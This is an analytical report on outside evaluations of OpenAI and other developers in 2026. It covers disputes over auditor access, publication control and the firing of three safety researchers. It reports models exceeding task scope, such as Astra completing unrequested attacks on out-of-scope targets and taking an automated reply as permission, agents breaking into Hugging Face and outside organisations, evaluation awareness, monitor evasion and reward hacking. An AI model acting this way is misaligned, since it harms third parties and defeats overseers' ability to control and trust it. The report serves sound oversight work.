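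One of the four claims is that training did not incentivise subversion. To check it, Apollo has to see which behaviour earned rewards. According to UA.News, OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and a way to query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo could use these to look for tasks on which a model scored well by evading a check, then test whether later checkpoints evaded checks more often.

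Apollo will also examine the claim that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion. However, a model may recognise the test, and joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. If the tests find no subversion, that could therefore mean either that the model doesn't try to subvert its controls or that it noticed it was being observed.

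The claim about internal use is that models have not attempted subversion while working inside OpenAI. Because it covers every session, it is much easier to refute than to confirm. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 random sessions and found no attempt. If models attempted subversion in 1 session in 1,000, the chance that the sample contained none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. That rate would therefore be only just compatible with the sample, but it would mean about a thousand attempts at a company running a million sessions.

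The remaining claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, for instance in a model's chain of thought. The claim about internal use depends on this one, because if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, clean records are weak evidence of what it tried to do.

Apollo plans to examine the claims in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the rest. By early December it was objecting that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI's list doesn't show how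 much of each kind of evidence Apollo receives. But if Meinke is right, a favourable finding about training would apply to a small part of what the claim covers. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale think the limits could leave Apollo with no definite result.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

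METR had wanted a much broader assessment, though. In October it published an alignment assessment plan that proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and Zvi notes that it had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". METR's proposal is public, so anyone can compare the two and see what OpenAI did not agree to. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Zvi quotes, called the collaboration extremely narrow. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. They intend it to be broader than an earlier exercise in which METR stress-tested the monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

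Transluce will review the alignment evaluations that OpenAI applies after post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It will assess how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The findings could also be useful for later models if OpenAI keeps using the same evaluations. But Transluce could find the evaluations excellent without judging whether a particular model is safe.

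Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI debug them. They will publish some of what they learn, but OpenAI described its own researchers as the "primary audience", according to ITPro. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025, as Bak-Coleman pointed out. Neither the investment nor the reported takeover interest shows bias, and the work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers have reason to hesitate before counting it as an independent check.

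All four mandates deal with models that misbehave on their own, so none bears directly on whether a released model would help someone make a weapon. Zvi objects that no assessor is asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's primary function. An assessor might still come across a broken commitment while doing other work.

### Blocking a test without forbidding it

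Under these agreements, OpenAI can prevent a test without forbidding it, most directly by declining access to something the test needs. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. The agreement also limits access to particular claims, models and periods. The grounds for withholding information are reasonable, since outsiders add to the risk of theft and some records are hard to extract from the systems that hold them. OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but an assessor who is told that a dataset is too sensitive to share can't easily tell whether it is also unfavourable without seeing it.

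A developer can also allow a test but refuse the access needed to interpret its result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, Steidley argues, outsiders need access to training data and evaluation logs to establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

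OpenAI must also approve the people who do the evaluation. Transluce says that OpenAI reviews Transluce's embedded staff before the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would vet outsiders before showing them unreleased models, and checking for conflicts may also protect the evaluator's reputation. But in a small field, a developer could block a test by rejecting individuals. If only two people at an evaluator know how to examine a certain kind of training record, rejecting both prevents the examination, even though the published scope will still include it. An evaluator could address this by reporting how many people the developer rejected and why.

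OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Interviews matter because written records mostly describe how a system is supposed to work, and the people who run it know where practice differs. An engineer might mention that a monitor failed for a weekend, or that everyone ignores a certain alert. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees "help you find your blind spots". A company that picks the interviewees can, perhaps unintentionally, steer assessors towards employees who are well informed but cautious. OpenAI says it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

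Too little time can limit an evaluation just as a refusal can. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on site, and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. In their report, according to Mother Jones, they warned that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, people could have read more of the records themselves. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to the middle of January, including the end-of-year holidays. Transluce calls the exercise a pilot, and six weeks seems long enough to find out what a longer assessment would need, but probably too short to judge fully how OpenAI tests alignment.

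Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to share the full results of one evaluation, for example, Transluce could report the refusal and explain which question it therefore couldn't answer, without revealing anything in the results. This would give OpenAI a reason to consider refusals more carefully.

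Transluce can also escalate disagreements, first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce may raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets people who don't run the project Transluce wants to examine review a refusal, although they are still part of OpenAI's own governance.

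The promise to report refusals has limits. Transluce can't request a document it doesn't know exists, and an evaluator may drop an idea in early negotiations, before making a formal request that could be refused. OpenAI's footnote about METR is valuable because it describes a scope that shrank before the work began.

Apollo Research has a similar protection, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. Meinke's complaint in December looks like an early use of this right, made while OpenAI still had time to respond by widening access.

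### The October dismissals

OpenAI's rules about conversations between employees and assessors came six weeks after a dispute about such conversations. In the week before 8 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it.

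An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had confirmed that the three fired researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that the company defended the decision again after the researchers went public, citing a "significant breach of trust".

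The researchers call these reasons pretexts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

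In an open letter, the three said they had acted within OpenAI's working norms at the time. They had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's new, less monitorable model designs. They described one apparent slip, in which Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, and said she reported it to an executive.

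OpenAI and the researchers both say that communication with an outside safety organisation was part of the matter, but they disagree about whether it broke any rule and whether OpenAI had other grounds for dismissing them. OpenAI's statements are hard to test because they describe a type of misconduct and no particular act. Employers often have legal reasons for saying little about a dismissal, so the vagueness isn't evidence that the researchers are right. Zvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers anyway, largely because of OpenAI's record, but that record doesn't settle what happened.

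For a reader of evaluation reports, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An employee who believes Korbak lost his job for talking to METR will probably be more careful in an interview with METR, whatever the real cause was. OpenAI's list of approved interviewees might help, since people on the list know they have permission. But a junior engineer who isn't on it and has noticed something odd now has a strong reason to keep quiet.

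The researchers also asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a reason to abandon its commitment to embedded auditors. According to KJZZ, OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. It later signed with METR, and the argument since then has been about the terms.

### Employee-like access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The phrase is vague, because a large company doesn't let every employee see everything. METR suggested a workable meaning in October, in a passage that Mother Jones quotes. It wrote that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". On that reading, someone assessing alignment could see what OpenAI's alignment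 researchers see, but would not be entitled to unrelated records such as payroll.

OpenAI's critics say the November terms fall well short of even that. They object to the lack of Slack access, the limits on interviews, and the use of short-term pilots. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company business only with approved coworkers. Korbak made the more basic objection, in a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose if the company brings auditors in for one defined task and gives them less access than its own staff have. An employee who notices something strange in a neighbouring project can look into it, but an assessor with four claims to check has to ask permission and may never come near that project.

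Balesni wrote, in a statement that Zvi reproduces, that during his last week at OpenAI he watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and he says nobody had a good answer. All three dismissed researchers think OpenAI is walking the pledge back. They have a grievance against the company, but they also saw some of the negotiations.

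OpenAI says that assessors under the four agreements receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems. It hasn't claimed that this amounts to employee-like access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, including those that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI developed its protocols with input from the assessors and says the protocols balance access against security and confidentiality. It calls the agreements a first phase.

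This defence has some merit. OpenAI can discipline an employee who misuses its secrets, but it has much less power over a visitor from another organisation. Internal messages also contain much that no safety assessor needs, including personal matters and legal advice. A pilot in which both sides learn how to handle such material is a sensible way to begin. But these reasons for taking time over a promise of employee-like access were as apparent in September, when Altman made the promise, as they were in November.

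Transluce has settled the factual part of the dispute. It says that working inside OpenAI will let it see information that external evaluators have generally not had, but that this access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce negotiated and accepted these terms and hopes to come back in 2027, so it had little to gain by understating its access. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had also said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

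It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has dropped the pledge or is slowly carrying it out. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is a much weaker promise than Altman's, and the four agreements plausibly satisfy it. Zvi reads the company's silence about the September pledge as a sign of retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to something better. The follow-up assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 should help settle the question. They intend it to have broader and deeper access but have not finalised the details.

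Altman was matching Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. The two developers' promises are worded almost identically, so it is more important to compare the terms that followed. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a British AI company. Payment deserves particular attention here because Faculty sells AI services to clients, whereas METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Readers should know whether Faculty does other business with Anthropic, a conflict that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out if the business were significant. The best test of whether Faculty's access is "employee-level" is what happens when its staff ask for a record or an interview that the original agreement didn't mention. If Anthropic has to approve each request, Faculty is in much the same position as Transluce, and it would again help to publish a list of what the evaluator asked for and what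 the developer declined.

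## Which models and deployment paths were tested

Even an evaluation that addresses the right question can test the wrong system. To rule this out, a scope statement must specify the checkpoint, which safeguards were on, the tools, the reasoning setting, the deployment path, the test dates, and any changes the developer made afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of OpenAI's Astra models, published in September and December 2026, provide examples of most of these details.

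### The fields of a scope statement

The December test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

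OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This leaves open whether the two versions differ only in their safeguards. If so, AISI's finding about capability also applies to the released model. If OpenAI also continued training, the released model could be better or worse at hacking than the one AISI tested. OpenAI could resolve this by disclosing the checkpoint's date and whether training continued after it.

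"Safeguards off" can describe several conditions. OpenAI uses three layers against cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run around it, and offline detection, in which the company looks for misuse afterwards and disrupts it. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, and a tester who wants to remove those needs a different version of the model. Offline detection hardly affects a test, because the tester's account won't be closed for misuse. A scope statement should therefore address each layer separately.

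Zero Energy, the simulated target, had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in defences because they worked badly in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

Tools include the harness, also called scaffolding. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding can significantly affect performance even when the underlying model is unchanged. AISI said that better scaffolding or a human guiding the agent might have improved the results, and it described the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. That description seems slightly too strong, because other conditions made the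 test easier. There were no defenders, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Describing the tasks also helps readers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security evaluation company Irregular, explains in its section on the testing configuration that one set of tasks uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. Success on those tasks therefore meant finding a real weakness.

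The reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and evaluators usually also cap the total computation it can use. AISI has found that raising these caps changes measured capability and how fast the field appears to progress, according to a summary on its blog. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the words and parts of words a model reads and writes), so if AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, it would have recorded at least half of the twelve successes as failures. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A 24-hour limit would have made GPT-6 Astra, the older model, look much weaker, although both models solved the test in every run they finished.

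The reasoning effort setting matters for behaviour as well as skill. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found Astra showing awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. The rate may differ at a faster setting.

A scope statement needs the dates when testing started and ended, since the publication date may be months later. Test environments also reflect a particular date. The computers in Zero Energy had security patches only from before September 2026, so a company with later patches differs from the simulated one in a way that might matter.

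Changes after the test are the hardest field to complete, because the developer may not have made them yet when it publishes. A later update that adds a tool, relaxes a classifier or gives more people access can make an accurate scope statement out of date. The developer could therefore state which changes would lead it to repeat the test.

### A tested version that differed from the released one

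The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one involves Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 with weights anyone can download. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score, which ranked second on the site's leaderboard, came from a different version of Maverick than the one Meta released.

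Meta earned its LM Arena score with an experimental version of the model optimised for conversation. This version gave long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis, which voters seemed to like. Meta's announcement described it as experimental, but many readers thought the score belonged to the model they could download. LM Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own leaderboard policies. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LM Arena added it.

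Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, and Meta was free to experiment with variants. The error was attaching one version's result to another version's name. Outsiders could correct it within days because they had the released weights and could run the comparison again. With a closed model, they might have access to the released version but not the earlier checkpoint, so they would depend on the developer to explain any difference between the two.

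### One model behind several products

Developers can also offer the same model weights to different users with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A test of what the model knows about hacking with all safeguards removed is informative about both products, but a test of whether Fable 5.1 refuses dangerous requests applies only to Fable 5.1, since Mythos 5.1 may respond differently to the same requests.

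OpenAI uses one name for versions of a model with different safeguards, while Anthropic uses two. The public version of GPT-6 Astra allows defensive work such as secure code review but blocks advanced uses such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Trusted users in a restricted programme called Daybreak will eventually be able to use Astra for more complex work, with looser safeguards. Android Central also reports that Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench. That score presumably comes from a version without the public blocks, because a model that refuses to create exploits would be unlikely to score 100% on a test that requires them.

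Either way of naming products can mislead readers about which models a finding covers. They may not realise that a finding about Anthropic's Mythos also bears on Fable, or they may apply a finding about OpenAI's Astra to a version it doesn't fit. Developers are increasingly putting their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic does this with Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and Google does it with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

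A test of Astra's public version is little help in judging Daybreak, even if the weights are identical. If OpenAI relaxes Daybreak's safeguards in stages, a test done at launch will become less informative with each stage. A scope statement should list every deployment path the developer offers, including those nobody tested.

### What the September test of Astra implies

AISI's September report covers a test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release, run in a simulation with the cyber classifiers switched off. AISI was testing whether the model would stay within the limits of a security task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the task's scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

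AISI chose tasks likely to lead Astra to attack someone, and most users ask for nothing similar. AISI had also switched off some of OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block such attacks. The 29.2% figure therefore isn't the share of public Astra sessions in which the model attacks someone. To estimate that share, a reader would need to know how often real tasks resemble AISI's and how often the safeguards stop an attempt.

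Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 resembles the test and the safeguards stop 95% of attacks (both numbers are invented). Multiplying 0.0001 by 0.292 and by 0.05 gives about 1.5 completed attacks per million sessions. If the safeguards stop only half of attacks, the rate is ten times higher. Of the three numbers, only 0.292 comes from AISI's test, which was a simulation.

The test provides evidence about the underlying model. If someone bypasses the classifiers, or a later update weakens them, the model may still have the tendency AISI observed. AISI thinks it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. The finding is also more relevant to Daybreak than to the public version because the test used weaker protections, though how relevant depends on which safeguards OpenAI relaxes.

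AISI's main reservation was that the model may have detected signs of the simulation and changed its behaviour, which could bias the figure in either direction. The model might behave more cautiously than it would outside a test, or it might attack more readily because it treats an attack on an imaginary target as harmless. The comparison between models could also be biased, because a newer model may be better at detecting a simulation.

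The instructions affected the result as well. When AISI rewrote them to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person might have refused, so the rate of completed attacks could be lower when someone is supervising the agent, though many people use agents to avoid having to supervise the work.

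OpenAI reports that Astra broke security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol across its alignment evaluations as a whole, but AISI found one serious kind of violation more than four times as often in Astra. Both findings can be correct, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. Readers can reconcile the two only if both organisations disclose which situations they tested.

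### Models that only the developer uses

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that only the company's staff use may not have one. A card for a released model may also leave out what happened while the model was still internal. Unlike customers, staff can give a model access to internal resources such as the company's code and computing clusters, and they may run it with fewer safeguards.

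Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened on this path. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its own evaluations, after a mistake left a testing environment connected to the internet. Even a thorough outside evaluation of ChatGPT or the Claude app would not have tested conditions like these.

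Monitoring is particularly important inside the company, where staff may need a model that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI says in its system card for Astra that the model could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. The finding therefore shows more about whether the model can evade monitors than whether it is inclined to. Both matter for internal deployment, and tests of customer-facing safeguards don't measure either.

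The embedded assessments described in the previous section address this path more directly, because they cover training and internal use. People outside those assessments learn about internal use mostly from what companies publish around a product release. When OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, for example, it said it had paused a large training run, restarted it on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones. A company has less reason to publish such an account of a model it never sells.

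A scope statement could cover internal use without revealing much. It would need the date staff began using the model, a general description of what the model could access, the kind of monitoring used, and whether any outsider tested the model under those conditions. If no outside evaluation covered internal use, it would be useful for the developer to state that in the system card.

### Three levels of access

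An evaluator may have the right version of a model and still be able to examine very little of it. Charnock and colleagues developed a taxonomy to give evaluators and developers a common vocabulary for describing these limits. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time to study it.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into three depths. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients (which show how changing the model would change its output). They then define three levels that combine depth of access with information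 and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, chains of thought and versions without refusals or classifiers | System prompt, tools, training topics, a list of safeguards and their performance, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low risk |
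| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and classifier responses | Adds detailed settings and the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients and direct access to classifiers | Adds the contents of datasets, full internal reports and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or when the release decision depends on the result |

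Deeper access to a model, such as to its token probabilities, can let an evaluator measure rare behaviour that ordinary sampling would probably miss. A model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it would give a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has a 99% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with deeper access can calculate how likely it is by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the harmful answer. This works only for answers the evaluator can write down in advance, and there may be thousands of ways to word the same dangerous advice.

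Access to only the public product falls below AL1. The product's safeguards interfere with measuring capability, and request limits may make tests too small to be statistically reliable.

The paper presents AL1 as the minimum that the EU's code of practice for AI models requires. Evaluators have often had less than that. For example, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The paper argues that developers can already provide AL2, though it reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outsider trying white-box methods on a closed model.

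A longer evaluation leaves more time for the model to change before release. A developer may change a model considerably in the last four weeks (twenty business days), so even a careful evaluation could cover a checkpoint too different from the version the public gets. A short repeat test on the final version would help, and would take much less work than starting again.

A scope statement should also list the items the evaluator could access and use the access level, if at all, as a summary, because sources define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues include the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) in AL1. A report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three labels but moves both items to AL2. An evaluator who writes "we had AL1 access" could therefore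 mean two different things.

### The security case for limiting access

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) makes the developers' concerns specific. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and AI company staff. Google, itself a developer, supported the project. The report's access–risk matrix rates each combination of access type and harm type as high, medium or low. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it.

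| What the evaluator can reach | Risks that the matrix rates high |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Bypassing the model's safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering with the model; bypassing safeguards; use for real-world harm; access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |
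| Training data | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the evaluation |

Any of this can happen even if the evaluator isn't malicious. In 2023 Meta shared an early LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Nobody can take back weights once they are public. Stolen credentials are a more ordinary danger. An attacker who can't break into a large AI company may find it easier to break into a small nonprofit that has a login.

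In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of an AISI cybersecurity challenge and targeted real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. The models were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that ordinary customers can't buy. An evaluator that receives a model with its safeguards removed must also contain it, and AISI didn't fully manage to, even with a government's resources. AISI has since described changes to its security on its blog.

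The matrix has weaknesses as evidence. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily come from evaluations. Their summary also doesn't fully match the matrix. They put requests and answers among the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, but in the matrix they rate one risk from requests and answers as high and no risk from configuration above medium.

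Hurel and colleagues recommend matching each risk with a control, rather than simply giving evaluators less access. Examples include credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, and secure environments from which nobody can export the weights. Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument, and point out that evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. These controls are imperfect and take staff time, which may be scarce just before a release, but they weaken the case for refusing access on general security grounds.

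Readers can use the matrix to judge such refusals. A developer that won't let outsiders change a model's weights can cite four high ratings in its defense. Withholding the system prompt on security grounds is harder to justify, particularly if the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement. In either case, the scope statement can include the kind of access the developer refused and the risk it had in mind, since this information would help an attacker very little.

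## Who controls what is published

If the developer controls what goes into an evaluator's report, readers may learn very little from it, even if the evaluator had the right version of the model and plenty of access. Developers can exercise this control in several ways, and how much readers can learn depends heavily on which one they use.

### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

| Form of control | What the developer can do | What a reader can still learn | Disclosure that would reveal its use |
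|---|---|---|---|
| Advance sight | Read the report before publication and prepare a response | Everything the evaluator chose to publish | The dates when the developer received the draft and the evaluator published it |
| Comment | Suggest changes, which the evaluator may refuse | The evaluator's conclusions, perhaps in softer words | A list of the changes the evaluator made in response |
| Redaction | Remove material it considers confidential | The conclusions, with some of the evidence missing | A mark at each cut giving its ground, and a note of its effect on the conclusions |
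| Approval of the whole text | Stop or delay publication, or demand changes in return for consent | Only what the developer was willing to see in print | A list of every evaluation that took place, including unpublished ones |
| Bar on a subject | Rule out publication on a subject before the work starts | Nothing from the evaluation about that subject | The wording of the bar, published at the outset |

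Letting a developer see an evaluation before publication does readers almost no harm. It gives the developer time to close a security hole before the public reads about it, though also time to publish its own account first. The developer's comments are useful when they correct mistakes, which its engineers will often catch more easily than outsiders. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a suggestion, so the right to comment can give a developer more control over the report than it formally has.

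A right to redact and a right to approve publication have much the same effect when a developer only wants to protect a trade secret. They differ when the developer and evaluator disagree, because redacting means picking out particular words and leaving the rest of the report to appear, while a developer with approval rights can block the whole report by not replying. If a developer allows ten evaluations, three turn out badly, and it blocks two of those three, readers see eight reports, one of them unfavourable. Even if every report is accurate, the share of bad results among those published is 12.5%, compared with 30% among all ten evaluations.

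METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post", so readers know that OpenAI could have blocked it. But such a note can appear only on a report that the developer approved, so readers can't use these notes to count the reports that developers blocked.

A ban on publishing about a whole subject removes the most material, but it may bias the public record less than requiring the developer's approval does. The developer sets the ban before anyone knows the results, so it can't single out the bad ones, though it may ban a subject because it expects bad results. Readers who know the ban's wording also know which subject is missing from the record.

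### OpenAI's publication rules of November 2025

In a November 2025 post that also describes its payments to outside testers, OpenAI wrote that "we review and approve publications from third-party assessments" to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. This approval applies to the whole text. Accuracy is the broader ground, because confidentiality covers only certain kinds of information, while a review for accuracy could cover any conclusion that OpenAI thinks is mistaken. OpenAI named three reports that were published after such a review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5.

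An appendix contains what OpenAI calls illustrative excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One allows an evaluator to use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The definition of confidential information is very broad and includes OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", everything those models produce, and any work the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the term also covers "versions and snapshots".

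On a strict reading, this covers most testing before release. An evaluator who tests an April checkpoint has tested a snapshot that the public may never get, even if OpenAI releases a later version under the same name in June. A strict reading also covers a helpful-only version, which OpenAI would not release. The evaluator may have learned a great deal about the model's capabilities from either version, but would need OpenAI's permission to publish any of those findings.

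The excerpts also count "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential. An evaluator under those terms could not tell readers about OpenAI's right of approval unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI helped readers by publishing the language itself. Another excerpt is less restrictive, lifting confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret and exempting results that a researcher obtained from the generally available version and included in a non-commercial publication.

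### The Hugging Face investigation

The inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face is a detailed example of an evaluation in which the developer had a right of redaction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both the findings and the conditions under which the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract to METR. The three took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

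They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. OpenAI would let them describe the general scope and terms of the work, and could redact any other non-public information. The investigation had seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had deployed them internally or only tested them;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned about it;
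- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour.

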